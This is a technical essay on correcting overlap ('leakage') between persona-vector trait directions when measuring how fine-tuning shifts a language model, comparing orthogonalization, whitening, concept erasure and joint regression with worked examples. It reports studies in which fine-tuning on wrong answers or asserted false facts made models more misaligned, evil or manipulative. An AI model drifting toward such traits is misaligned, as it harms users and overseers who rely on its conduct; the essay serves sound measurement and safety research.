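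A related analysis suggests that readings on the three directions can vary separately. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also ran the twenty wrong-answer datasets through an unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B and projected the activations onto the same eight traits. Within each subject, the readings on all three leading traits tended to rise with wrongness. But across all twenty datasets, the readings' correlation with misalignment after training was 0.78 for machiavellianism, 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.05 for dishonesty. If one component had produced all three readings, they would have been proportional to one another, and their correlations with misalignment would have been the same size.

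Some of that difference comes from subject matter. The sports data scored below average on dishonesty even when the answers were badly wrong. The analysis also covers the training data, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuned models moved along more than one of the three directions.

Leakage alone cannot explain why the readings rose, because the fine-tune must first have caused some movement. That movement need not be along any of the eight traits. For example, a general tendency to give incorrect answers could overlap with dishonesty and overconfidence without being either. Correcting for overlap among the eight traits wouldn't remove leakage from a trait outside those eight.

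### Similar profiles, different misalignment

In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model the same false facts in two ways. One fact was that Remain had won the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership. For the "instructed-false" dataset, a prompt told the model to base its answers on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive-false" dataset, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. The researchers removed both prompts before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only the questions and answers. The instructed-false data produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

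The trait profiles of the two datasets looked similar. For seven of the facts, the researchers used the base model to take trait readings of the training answers, then subtracted the readings for matching true answers. Both datasets scored higher than the true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts. These readings compare datasets rather than models, but s = Ga applies to any difference between two average activations.

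If two profiles are identical, so are the underlying movements along the eight traits, and correcting for leakage won't separate them. If the profiles are only similar, the movements may still differ. For example, one dataset could contain more dishonesty and less hallucination than the other, but the readings would hardly differ if those two directions overlapped strongly. A correction might recover this difference, though it would also magnify the errors in the readings.

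Villegas-Suarez and colleagues favor another explanation, based on what the model believes after training rather than on leakage. They used a truthfulness probe to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the true fact as true. Among models trained on instructed-false data, this surviving belief had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment. The immersive-false data left most models believing the false fact. Belief after training depends on how the model learns from the data, so the data's profile may not reveal it, even with a correction.

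The profiles are also less alike than the averages suggest. In a fact-by-fact comparison, the instructed-false data scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. It scored clearly higher on dishonesty for four facts and on manipulativeness for three. The immersive-false data scored higher on evil and callousness for three facts each. The paper's claim that persona vectors cannot be used to distinguish the two framings is therefore too strong.

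A difference in sycophancy alone could produce this whole pattern if the sycophancy direction had positive cosines with dishonesty and manipulativeness and negative ones with evil and callousness. Those signs are plausible because sycophantic answers are often both warm and untruthful. But the expected leakage is small. With a cosine of 0.3 and equal spreads, a sycophancy difference of 0.56 would add only about 0.17 to dishonesty.

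Correcting for sycophancy could test whether dishonesty still differs, but it could not show what the sycophancy difference means. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that an instruction to assert a claim without qualification already requires compliance, so the sycophancy difference may reflect how they generated the data rather than what causes the misalignment.

### The advice model

Kumar and colleagues report shifts on seven traits (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, apathetic and humorous). The model they trained to imitate human advice rose sharply on the four traits quoted earlier, from +2.4 standard deviations on impolite to +1.5 on evil, and became less optimistic. The models they trained on selected model-written replies or with reinforcement learning shifted by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations on any trait.

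The contrast between these training methods holds without a correction. All the models' replies went through the same frozen reader and were measured along the same directions, so leakage can't explain why one profile is large and the others are small. Leakage does make Kumar and colleagues' claim that imitation caused a *broad* shift in character doubtful, because a change in one or two traits could register on most of the seven.

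The evil reading in particular could be entirely leakage. Suppose the imitation model moved 1.8 units along impolite and 1.2 along apathetic, but not along evil. Suppose also that each pair of these three directions has a cosine of 0.5 and that the traits have equal spreads. The readings would then be:

- impolite: 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4
- apathetic: 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.1
- evil: 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.5

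These match the published figures exactly. Because the cosines are assumed, the calculation shows only that the profile is compatible with no movement along the evil direction, not that there was none.

A single movement along impolite would less easily produce the rest of the profile. If the traits have equal spreads, impolite would need a cosine of 0.88 with apathetic, about the highest that any of the published studies found between two traits, as well as 0.67 with humorous and 0.63 with evil.

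Other data from the study suggest that impolite and apathetic are partly separate. Kumar and colleagues had the original model read 1,652 human replies, which they grouped by the kind of advice given. Compared with the average human reply, replies that challenged the person without offering a way forward scored +0.75 on impolite and +0.65 on apathetic. Replies that challenged the person constructively scored +0.44 and +0.22. The ratio of apathetic to impolite is 0.87 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. A single component would give the same ratio in both. The constructive group has only 199 replies, so sampling error may account for some of the difference.

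The imitation model's behavior is evidence that its manner really changed. When the human reply to a situation was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the replies from three versions of the imitation model were unconstructive challenges. Human raters also judged the imitation models' advice more harmful than the original model's. Neither result shows whether the model became more evil or only ruder and more apathetic. To find out, Kumar and colleagues would need to test for replies that are malicious but polite and attentive, which should not become more common if only rudeness and apathy increased.

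## Orthogonalizing the directions, fully or in part

Leakage comes from the cosines between trait directions, so an obvious remedy is to replace the directions with ones at right angles to each other. Several orthogonalization methods do this, and their results differ even with only two traits.

In the worked example, the evil and deception directions have a cosine of 0.6. The fine-tune moved the model 2 units along deception, with no separate movement along evil, so the raw readings are 1.2 for evil and 2.0 for deception. A correction that attributed the whole shift to deception would reduce the evil reading to 0 and leave the deception reading at 2.0.

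### Gram–Schmidt

The Gram–Schmidt procedure takes the directions one at a time:

1. Put the traits in an order and keep the first direction unchanged.
2. From the next direction, subtract its projection onto every new direction made so far.
3. Scale the remainder to length one, then repeat step 2 for the next trait.

If e_k stands for the new directions, the remainder for trait j is

u_j = d_j − Σ_{k<j} (e_kᵀd_j) e_k,

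and e_j is u_j divided by its length.

If evil comes first, its direction and its reading of 1.2 don't change. The new deception direction is the old one minus 0.6 times the evil direction, divided by 0.8 to restore its length, so the deception reading becomes (2.0 − 0.6 × 1.2)/0.8 = 1.6. If deception comes first, its reading stays at 2.0 and the evil reading becomes (1.2 − 0.6 × 2.0)/0.8 = 0.

Putting deception first gives the right answer here only because deception is the trait that changed. If the fine-tune had moved the model 2 units along evil instead, the same order would have given 1.2 for deception and 1.6 for evil.

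The first trait's direction does not change, so its reading still contains all the leakage from the other traits. Each later direction keeps only what its trait does not share with earlier traits. Mumford, Poline and Poldrack (2015), in *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models*, describe the same effect in regression models of brain scans, where orthogonalizing assigns everything the variables share to one of them. In their simulation, a stimulus had a true effect of 1 and the feedback after it had a true effect of 2. When they orthogonalized the feedback variable with respect to the stimulus, the estimated effect of the stimulus rose to about 3.

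A longer list of traits gives more room for arbitrary results. Seven traits can be ordered in 5,040 ways. A trait's reading depends only on which traits come before it, but that still allows up to 64 different readings per trait.

When directions overlap strongly, the later ones can lose their meaning after Gram–Schmidt. In *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance*, Anglade, Lehalle and Massy (2026) measured how prominent narratives were in news articles by projecting article vectors onto narrative vectors. The twelve narrative vectors in their example had cosines above 0.9. Gram–Schmidt left the first vector, for extreme heat, unchanged, and that vector was then more similar to the original vector for conflict in the Middle East than the new Middle East vector was. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.92, orthogonalizing the second against the first gives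 a new vector whose cosine with the original second vector is only 0.39, while the first vector's cosine with that original is still 0.92.

Trait directions usually overlap much less than that. In the evil and deception example, whichever direction comes second has a cosine of 0.8 with its original version. That is within the range Nghiem and colleagues found when they paraphrased their prompts, but here the change is systematic rather than random, so the label should reflect it, for example by saying "deception beyond evil" because "deception" alone would be inaccurate.

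Software can also reverse a direction. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) orthogonalized the Big Five directions of LLaMA 3 8B with QR decomposition, a standard routine that gives the same directions as Gram–Schmidt, except that some may be reversed. They report "signal retention" between −1.00 and 0.63 and attribute these values to the order of the traits. If retention is the cosine between the new and old directions, order can't be the whole explanation, because true Gram–Schmidt gives +1 for the first trait and never a negative value. The −1.00 is probably the first direction with its sign flipped. Checking that each new direction has a positive cosine with its original would detect such reversals.

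### Grounds for an order

An order of orthogonalization is justified when the analyst has a reason, independent of the readings, to give the shared part to one trait. Mumford and colleagues find few such cases in brain imaging, and most resemble subtracting the average age from everyone's age so that the model's constant term becomes the group average. The reason can also come from a definition. *The neural signature of information regularity in temporally extended event sequences* uses three measures of randomness and puts one last because it is defined as conditional on the trial information.

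For traits, the best reason to put one direction first is knowing that its contrast is cleaner. Ogasawara and colleagues controlled their warmth data more carefully than their sycophancy data, which is a reason to put warmth first and remove it from sycophancy. But if sycophancy consists partly of warmth, this removes a real part of the trait and leaves something like "agreeing with the user, apart from being friendly".

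The size of the raw readings is not a good reason for choosing an order. In the earlier example with callousness, evil had the largest raw reading even though it hadn't moved. Putting evil first and deception second would give 1.2 for evil, 0.35 for deception and 0.66 for callousness, so evil would lead by even more than it did in the raw readings.

When there is no reason to prefer one order, orthogonalizing in several orders and reporting the range of results at least shows how much the order matters. In the two-trait example, the range for evil is 0 to 1.2.

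### Symmetric orthogonalization

Symmetric orthogonalization avoids choosing an order by changing all the directions at once. It is also known as Löwdin orthogonalization, after the quantum chemist Per-Olov Löwdin. *LOCU* (2026), which uses it to combine training objectives, gives the formula for the new directions:

E = D G^(−1/2).

The new readings are therefore G^(−1/2)s. You can calculate G^(−1/2) by finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G, replacing each eigenvalue λ with 1/√λ, and rebuilding the matrix with the same eigenvectors. The new directions span the same space as the old ones, and reordering the traits only reorders the results.

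For evil and deception, the eigenvalues of G are 1.6 and 0.4, and G^(−1/2) has 1.19 on its diagonal and −0.40 elsewhere. This gives

- evil: 1.19 × 1.2 − 0.40 × 2.0 = 0.63
- deception: 1.19 × 2.0 − 0.40 × 1.2 = 1.90

*Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) illustrates the procedure for two directions, which turn away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular. Evil and deception start 53 degrees apart, so each turns by about 18 degrees. Each new direction then has a cosine of 0.95 with its original. Most directions in the paraphrase test were less close to their originals, so by that standard the new directions can still be called evil and deception.

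The evil reading is still wrong. Since s = Ga, the new readings equal G^(1/2)a, which is only partway from the raw readings Ga to the movements a. In the example, the weight of deception's movement in the evil reading falls from 0.6 to 0.32, and reordering or relabeling the directions won't reduce it further.

Whether 0.63 is an error depends on where the overlap came from. Suppose the model represents evil and deception at right angles, but each set of prompts also raised the other trait by a third as much as its own. The extracted directions would then have a cosine of 0.6, and symmetric orthogonalization would recover the model's original directions exactly. A shift of 2 units along the extracted deception direction would consist of 1.90 units of deception and 0.63 units of evil, so those readings would be right, and "0 and 2" would describe the shift in terms of two badly extracted directions.

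By the same reasoning, starting Gram–Schmidt with the evil direction is correct if that direction is clean and the deception prompts raised evil by three quarters as much as they raised deception. Both procedures assume that the model keeps the traits perpendicular and that the overlap is an artifact. Anglade and colleagues build this assumption into their theory, in which every article is a sum of perpendicular "pure" narratives plus an unrelated remainder. The assumption is doubtful for character traits, because Geng and colleagues found that the similarities between a model's trait directions match the associations people make between the traits. If the model represents deception with some evil in it, making the two directions perpendicular produces at least one direction that matches neither trait.

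### Whitening

Whitening, a more general version of this method from statistics, turns correlated variables into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. For trait readings, the Gram matrix G takes the place of the variables' covariance matrix, and any matrix W with WGWᵀ = I gives readings Ws on perpendicular directions. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that W can be G^(−1/2) followed by any rotation, so there are infinitely many solutions.

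In the example, the squares of the two corrected readings always add up to 4, the squared length of the shift. Whitening can produce any pair of numbers that meets this condition, including (0, 2), (1.41, 1.41) and (2, 0). Requiring perpendicular directions is therefore not enough to determine which trait moved. Which pair we get depends entirely on the extra condition used to choose one solution.

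Kessy and colleagues compare several such conditions. Symmetric whitening keeps the new variables as close as possible, on average, to the old ones. Cholesky whitening requires a triangular matrix and, like Gram–Schmidt, implicitly assumes an order for the variables. PCA whitening uses the principal components, so its variables summarize what the originals have in common. For evil and deception, PCA whitening would give readings of 1.79 on an axis for what the two share and 0.89 on an axis for how they differ.

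One test compared the methods on four measurements of iris flowers. With the symmetric method, applied after putting the measurements on a common scale, each new variable's correlation with its original was between 0.68 and 0.96. Cholesky whitening left one variable unchanged, but another had a correlation of only 0.27 with its original. With PCA whitening, the lowest correlation was 0.01. Trait directions from PCA whitening therefore need new names, such as "generally bad".

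Kessy and colleagues recommend putting variables on a common scale first. Trait vectors likewise need to be scaled to length one before symmetric orthogonalization. Otherwise, the method rotates the longest vectors least, and the result depends partly on how strongly each set of prompts happened to affect the model.

A set of directions with a high average cosine can also include one badly distorted trait. Anglade and colleagues therefore look for the perpendicular set whose *lowest* cosine with its original is as high as possible. They start from the symmetric solution and improve it step by step. With two directions, the two methods give the same answer. With more, their method keeps a trait that overlaps heavily with several others closer to its original direction, but moves the rest somewhat further from theirs. They point out that purity depends on the collection, because adding or removing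 one trait changes every direction. A reading for the evil trait corrected for seven traits therefore isn't comparable with one corrected for eight.

Regularized whitening removes only some of the overlap. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim give the formula

D′ = D((1 − γ)G + γI)^(−1/2),

written here with the directions as columns. The number γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the cosines before the correction uses them. At γ = 0 this is symmetric orthogonalization, and at γ = 1 nothing changes. With γ = 0.5 in the worked example, the readings are 0.97 for evil and 1.98 for deception after scaling the new directions to length one. Those directions still have a cosine of 0.37.

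Partial whitening is more stable because it amplifies measurement error less. When two directions have a cosine of 0.9, the smaller eigenvalue of G is 0.1, so full whitening multiplies anything along that axis, including measurement error, by 3.2. Partial whitening with γ = 0.5 multiplies it by 1.35.

It is unclear how well regularized whitening works on real trait directions. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim report cosines below 10⁻⁸ for it and the same signal retention (0.83 to 0.94) as for the symmetric method. Their formula can't produce cosines that small unless γ is practically zero, so they probably tested symmetric orthogonalization twice. Nghiem and colleagues applied the unregularized version to real fine-tuning shifts.

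### Residual directions

Gram–Schmidt makes the last trait's direction perpendicular to all the others. Residual directions are computed by treating each trait as if it came last. Each trait's direction is fitted as a weighted sum of all the other original directions, that sum is subtracted, and the remainder is scaled to length one. Mumford and colleagues suggest the same workaround for SPM, a brain-imaging program whose older versions automatically orthogonalized certain variables in the order they were entered. They advise running the model once with each variable last and keeping only that variable's result from each run.

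In the example, residual directions give 0 for evil and 1.6 for deception. The zero does not depend on the order in which the directions are orthogonalized. If a shift is a sum of movements along the listed directions, each residual direction measures only the movement along its own trait's direction.

The price is that the reading shrinks. If R_j² is the share of trait j's squared length that the other directions account for, the residual reading is

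a_j √(1 − R_j²).

Deception's R² is 0.36, so its residual reading is 0.8 times its movement, and a movement of 2 gives a reading of 1.6. This factor can differ between traits, so ranking traits by their readings can give the wrong order. For example, a movement of 2 along a trait with a factor of 0.5 gives a reading of 1.0, which is lower than the 1.2 from a movement of 1.2 along a trait that overlaps with no others. Dividing each residual reading by its factor removes the shrinkage and gives the joint coefficient.

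Removing several overlapping directions from another requires a joint fit, because subtracting each pairwise projection separately removes their common part more than once. If three unit directions all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, subtracting half of the second and half of the third from the first leaves a vector whose inner product with each of those two is −0.25. A joint fit subtracts a third of each instead, which brings both inner products to zero.

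Residual directions also aren't perpendicular to each other. Those for evil and deception have a cosine of −0.6, the negative of the original directions' cosine. The "orthogonalization" in Ogasawara and colleagues' paper is a change of coordinates that assigns each original direction its own axis. It doesn't make the trait directions perpendicular in the model's activation space. Applying it to a shift is algebraically the same as computing joint coefficients, so it would give 0 and 2 here.

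### What a residual direction means

Removing every other trait from a direction can change it so much that its label no longer fits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosines between its directions for the Big Five traits, including 0.68 between openness and extraversion. Given those cosines, removing the other four traits from the openness direction leaves a residual whose cosine with the original is about 0.65. That equals the worst result in Nghiem and colleagues' paraphrase test, though here the correction alone causes the change.

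Psychologists call the same operation partialling and have struggled with it for decades. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, used data on psychopathy and aggression from 696 prison inmates. They argue that the most important danger is not knowing what a variable represents once its overlap with the others is removed. For example, *Heterogeneity in the development of proactive and reactive aggression in childhood* notes that residual scores generally link psychopathy only to planned aggression, whereas raw scores link most of its components to both planned and reactive aggression. A researcher who saw only the residual scores could conclude that psychopathy is unrelated to reactive aggression.

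In *Perils of partialing*, even psychologists did poorly overall when they tried to predict how residual variables from pairs such as anxiety and depression would relate to basic personality traits. An analyst's guess that "evil without deception" means open cruelty is no more reliable, at least until someone reads the texts that score highest on it.

The cosine with the old direction isn't a sufficient test of meaning either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular vector to directions for formality, politeness and sentiment barely changed their effect on two models, with an average difference of about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations, depending on the model. Directions at quite different angles can therefore have nearly the same effect. But partialling removes the part most closely related to other traits,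 not a random part, so it will probably change the effect more. A residual direction should keep its full description, such as "evil with deception removed".

### Soft and selective projection

Soft projection removes a chosen fraction β of the overlap. For one pair of directions, the rule is

d_i ← d_i − β(d_iᵀd_j)d_j.

With β = 0.5, subtracting 0.3 times the deception direction from the evil direction lowers the evil reading from 1.2 to 1.2 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. The new direction has a length of 0.85, so rescaling it to length one raises the reading to 0.70. Reported numbers for the same correction will therefore differ depending on whether a study rescales the direction.

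Applying the same correction to deception, using the original evil direction, gives a reading of 1.92. The results of 0.70 and 1.92 are close to the symmetric ones because, when the cosines are small, G^(−1/2) is approximately the identity matrix minus half of each cosine off the diagonal. That approximation is exactly soft projection with β = 0.5 applied to every pair at once. Correcting both directions this way is almost a full symmetric orthogonalization, and leaves a cosine of only 0.07 between them. Correcting only the evil direction leaves a cosine of 0.35.

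After soft projection, the directions fit their trait names better than after full removal, but the scores are harder to interpret because the remaining leakage depends on β, and the geometry of the directions doesn't determine what β should be. The result also depends on the order of the updates if each one uses directions that earlier steps have already changed.

Selective orthogonalization applies the full correction only to pairs of directions whose cosine exceeds a threshold. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues used 0.5 in their steering experiments and don't report trying other values. They had first made all five personality directions perpendicular, but they report that this substantially reduced steering effectiveness, though they give no figure. They argue that some traits depend on shared structure that the model needs for coherent text, and that removing it pushes the directions outside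 the model's natural range of activations. The threshold was a compromise that removed the strongest overlaps and kept the rest.

That reason applies to steering and doesn't carry over directly to measurement. Steering requires a pattern rather than the filter needed to separate traits, so weak steering from a perpendicular direction is poor evidence that the direction reads the trait badly.

A fixed threshold also creates a jump. Suppose selective orthogonalization removes deception from evil and leaves deception unchanged. A movement of 2 along deception then adds nothing to evil if the cosine is 0.51, but adds 0.98 if the cosine is 0.49. Extracting the directions again from new prompts could easily move a pair across the threshold.

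Negative overlaps need attention too. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues state their rule for cosines above 0.5, which would cover openness and extraversion but not agreeableness and neuroticism, whose cosine is −0.55. That second pair leaks nearly as much, with the opposite sign. The later study by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim uses absolute values, which is better for measurement. There, selective orthogonalization reduced the largest cosine to 0.47, but signal retention fell as low as 0.63. Soft projection with β = 0.5, applied only above the same threshold, left a largest cosine of 0.53 and kept retention at 0.85 or higher.

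### Concept erasure

Concept erasure changes the activations instead of the directions. People usually use it to stop a model from relying on a protected attribute, such as gender, by making sure no linear classifier can detect it. The simplest version projects the activations onto the space perpendicular to the concept's direction.

In the example, the whole shift lay along deception, so projecting out deception leaves nothing and the evil reading is 0. Projecting out evil instead leaves a deception reading of 1.28, which is what the engineer got in the earlier example and is also the residual reading before scaling. When there is only one direction to remove, the reading is the same whether the analyst removes it from the shift or from the other trait's direction.

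Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats with a new classifier until none performs better than chance. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim describe it as greedy and order-dependent. It also removes filters (the weights a classifier uses to detect the concept) rather than patterns (the directions in which activations shift when the concept is present). If a deception classifier's weights had a cosine of 0.30 with the deception direction (the median for one model in the probe study described earlier), the first round would remove only 9% of the squared length of a shift along that direction. Later rounds would remove more, along with other information that happened to help the classifiers.

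LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) works in one step and doesn't require ordering the directions. It finds the smallest average change to the activations that makes a concept undetectable to any linear classifier. For a concept with two classes, it subtracts movement along the difference between the class averages, using the covariance of the activations to decide how much to subtract. Erasing deception therefore completely removes a shift exactly along the deception direction. How much of deception remains after erasing *evil* depends on the covariance, so it can't be calculated from the cosine of 0.6 alone.

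Both methods discard everything connected with the erased concept, so they don't divide a shift between traits. They are better suited to checking whether movement along one trait's direction alone can explain another trait's reading. For example, if the evil reading is still large after an analyst erases deception, movement along deception alone cannot explain it. The analyst should call the remaining reading "evil after erasing deception", and comparing it with an ordinary evil reading requires applying the same erasure to both models.

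### The answers side by side

All the readings below describe the same shift. For regularized whitening and soft projection, the new directions have length one, and each method's setting is 0.5.

| Procedure | Evil | Deception | Depends on order? | When the answer fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw readings | 1.2 | 2.0 | No | The question is how far the model moved toward each trait, whatever the source |
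| Gram–Schmidt, evil first | 1.2 | 1.6 | Yes | The model separates the traits, and only the deception prompts mixed them |
| Gram–Schmidt, deception first | 0 | 2.0 | Yes | The model separates the traits, and only the evil prompts mixed them |
| Symmetric (Löwdin) | 0.63 | 1.90 | No | The model separates the traits, and both sets of prompts mixed them equally |
| Regularized whitening | 0.97 | 1.98 | No | Stability matters more than removing all the overlap |
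| Residual directions | 0 | 1.6 | No | The question is whether each trait moved separately, not how far |
| Soft projection, both traits | 0.70 | 1.92 | Only if updates are sequential | An approximation to the symmetric answer is enough |
| Selective, removing deception from evil | 0 | 2.0 | Yes | As for Gram–Schmidt with deception first, because 0.6 is above the threshold |
| Erasing deception from the shift | 0 | 0 | No | The question is whether evil's reading survives without deception |

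## Regressing the shift on all directions at once

Residual directions correctly give a reading of 0 for evil, but they give 1.6 for deception, which moved 2 units. Fitting the whole shift as a weighted sum of the trait directions gives weights of 0 and 2, called the joint coefficients. They estimate the movements a in the leakage formula s = Ga, so we calculate them by solving that formula for a.

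### The least-squares fit

A shift has thousands of entries and a study measures perhaps seven traits, so a weighted sum of the trait directions will almost never match the shift exactly. Least squares chooses the weights that make the leftover as short as possible, by minimizing

‖δ − Da‖².

At the minimum the derivative with respect to a is zero, which means Dᵀ(δ − Da) = 0. In other words, the leftover is perpendicular to every trait direction. Rearranging gives DᵀDa = Dᵀδ. The left side is Ga and the right side is the vector of raw readings s, so

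a = G⁻¹s.

The Gram matrix has an inverse as long as no trait direction is a linear combination of the others. The formula uses only the raw readings and the cosines in that matrix, so anyone can apply it to a published profile without access to the model if the paper also gives the matrix.

For evil and deception, with a cosine of 0.6, G⁻¹ has 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.5625 on its diagonal and −0.6/(1 − 0.36) = −0.9375 elsewhere. The raw readings of 1.2 and 2.0 then give

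- evil: 1.5625 × 1.2 − 0.9375 × 2.0 = 0
- deception: 1.5625 × 2.0 − 0.9375 × 1.2 = 2.0

The fit also recovers the correct changes in the two longer examples. In the first, only deception moved, but four traits had nonzero raw readings. The joint coefficients are 2 for deception and 0 for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, regardless of the cosines among those three. In the second, deception and callousness each moved by 1 unit, but evil had the largest raw reading. The joint coefficients are 1 for deception, 1 for callousness and 0 for evil.

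Most studies still measure traits one at a time. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, score a model on each of the Big Five by locating its activations under a neutral prompt on the line between the average trait-suppressing and trait-showing activations. This amounts to five regressions with one variable each. The scores are stable across sets of questions. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard deviation across ten sets was 2.5 points out of 100, compared with 15.3 when a judge model scored open-ended answers. But leakage between traits would be much the same in every set, so stable scores don't show that it is absent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that correlated directions blur comparisons between traits, and leave joint estimation to future work.

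### The dual basis

Each joint coefficient is also a projection of the shift, a_j = d*_jᵀδ, where d*_j is column j of DG⁻¹. These columns form the dual basis of the trait directions. Because (DG⁻¹)ᵀD is the identity matrix, d*_j has an inner product of 1 with its own trait direction and 0 with every other. For evil, the dual vector is 1.5625 times the evil direction minus 0.9375 times the deception direction. A movement along deception therefore adds 1.5625 × 0.6 − 0.9375 = 0 to the evil coefficient. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the trait direction is the pattern and the dual vector is the filter.

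The dual vector points the same way as the residual direction, but its length is 1/√(1 − R_j²) instead of 1, where R_j² is the share of trait j's squared length that the other directions account for. For deception the length is 1/0.8 = 1.25, which scales the residual reading of 1.6 up to 2.

Econometricians call this relation the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. A variable's coefficient in a multiple regression equals the coefficient from regressing the outcome on that variable's residual alone, which is the part the other variables don't account for. The residual of the deception direction after removing evil has a squared length of 0.64 and an inner product of 1.28 with the shift, so deception's coefficient is 1.28/0.64 = 2.

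The theorem also shows that the two methods lead to the same conclusion about whether a trait moved separately. A trait's residual reading is zero exactly when its joint coefficient is zero, and rescaling multiplies the coefficient and its standard error by the same factor.

### The unexplained share

The squared length of the fitted part Da is aᵀs, so the trait directions explain

aᵀs / ‖δ‖²

of the shift's squared length. In the worked pair this is (0 × 1.2 + 2 × 2.0)/4, or 100%, because the example contains no other movement. Real shifts can contain a great deal of it. Ogasawara and colleagues, whose change of coordinates gives the same coefficients, store the leftover separately and add it back after steering.

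Seven random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would explain about 7/4,096, or 0.2%, of a random shift. Trait directions that explained 5% would far exceed this rough benchmark but leave 95% of the shift unexplained. The benchmark is too easy to beat because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Directions for ordinary features of text would give a fairer benchmark. For another comparison, Nghiem and colleagues built a set of such directions covering verbosity, formality, technicality, humor, concreteness, warmth and creativity.

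Calculating the explained share requires the length of the shift, which a trait profile doesn't include, so papers that report joint coefficients should report the share too. Two fine-tunes with identical coefficients could differ greatly in how much else changed.

### Omitted traits

A regression can correct only for the traits it includes. If the panel (the list of traits in the regression) contains evil but not deception, the joint coefficient for evil equals its raw reading, 1.2. The fit explains 36% of the shift, and an analyst would conclude that the fine-tune made the model more evil.

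In general, if the shift includes b units along an omitted direction z, the estimated coefficients are

a + b·G⁻¹Dᵀz.

The second term is the result of regressing z on the panel. It is zero only if z is perpendicular to every trait direction.

A large explained share doesn't rule this out. Suppose the panel contains evil, hallucination and sycophancy, at right angles to each other, and the only movement is again 2 units along the missing deception direction. The coefficients are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, and together they explain 70% of the shift, but the output doesn't show that none of the three traits moved. A small explained share doesn't prove there is a problem either, because movement perpendicular to the whole panel doesn't affect the coefficients.

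The obvious way to guard against omitted directions is to include any trait that the training data might plausibly have changed, along with features such as answer length and formality. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests including directions for any values the user wants to leave unchanged when steering. Some omitted movements, such as a component shared by all the traits, are harder to cover by adding more directions.

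Adding a trait to the panel avoids the bias that omitting it would introduce into the coefficients, but it also makes them less precise, because a new trait usually overlaps with those already there. When Pan and colleagues went from 4 values to 8, 10 and 12, the condition number of their Gram matrix rose from 24.4 to 158, 209 and 330.

### Weighting by the covariance of activations

Ordinary least squares treats a leftover of a given length as equally important whichever way it points. But a model's activations vary a lot in some directions just because prompts differ, and hardly at all in others. Generalized least squares takes this into account by minimizing (δ − Da)ᵀΣ⁻¹(δ − Da), where Σ is a covariance matrix of the activations. The solution is

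a = (DᵀΣ⁻¹D)⁻¹DᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The weights affect the coefficients only when part of the shift lies outside the span of the trait directions. In the worked pair the whole shift lies within the span, so the coefficients are still 0 and 2. Suppose instead that there is a single trait direction, along the first of two axes, and the shift is 1 unit along each axis. Ordinary least squares gives the trait a coefficient of 1. If ordinary activations vary equally along both axes with a correlation of 0.5, the weighted coefficient is 0.5. Movement along the second axis usually comes with half as much movement along the first, so the weighted fit attributes only the remaining half to the trait. Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example works the same way, with a channel that has no brain signal helping to remove noise from one that does.

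Σ is hard to choose and estimate. The covariance across prompts mostly describes how activations differ between topics and tones of voice. Weighting by it makes sense only if the part of the fine-tune's shift that the panel doesn't cover lies along similar directions, and I know of no reason to assume it does.

The estimate is also fragile. The 115 prompts used by Nghiem and colleagues would give a covariance matrix of rank 114 at most, which has no inverse in a space of thousands of dimensions. An analyst would need many more activations or would have to adjust the matrix to make it invertible, in which case the coefficients would depend on the adjustment.

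Steering researchers have tried related weightings. Pan and colleagues describe COAST, a method that limits the side effects of one steering direction by weighting movements with the second moments of the activations. They also tested a Gram matrix weighted by how strongly each movement changes the model's output probabilities. Its entries were about 0.0001, and inverting it magnified the estimation noise so much that the vector of steering coefficients had a length of about 3.4 million. Scaled back to a usable size, the coefficients pushed all four values up by similar amounts. Inverting any poorly estimated Gram matrix can fail this way, including one weighted by the covariance of activations instead.

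### Collinearity

Even with the right panel, overlap makes joint coefficients less precise than raw readings. Suppose the measured shift has random error with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Each raw reading then has a standard error of σ, while the joint coefficient for trait j has a standard error of

σ / √(1 − R_j²).

For a pair of traits with cosine c, the multiplier is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6, 2.29 at 0.9 and 3.20 at 0.95. With more than two traits, R_j² depends on all the other traits together. The personality cosines that Bhandari, Fay and colleagues published imply a multiplier of about 1.5 for openness, and the cosines from Pan and colleagues imply about 2.2 for social justice.

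These figures assume all the readings come from the same measured shift, so their errors are correlated to the same degree that the directions overlap. If each trait had its own set of measurement prompts, the errors would be independent, and the multipliers would rise to 1.82 at a cosine of 0.6 and 7.1 at 0.9.

The errors in the two coefficients are also negatively correlated, so when one is too high the other tends to be too low. At a cosine of 0.95, the sum of the coefficients has a standard error of about 1.0σ and their difference has one of about 6.3σ. The regression therefore estimates how far the model moved along what the two traits share quite precisely, but gives very little information about how to divide that movement between them. The ratio of the two standard errors is the square root of the condition number, which is 39 at this cosine, giving a ratio of about 6.2.

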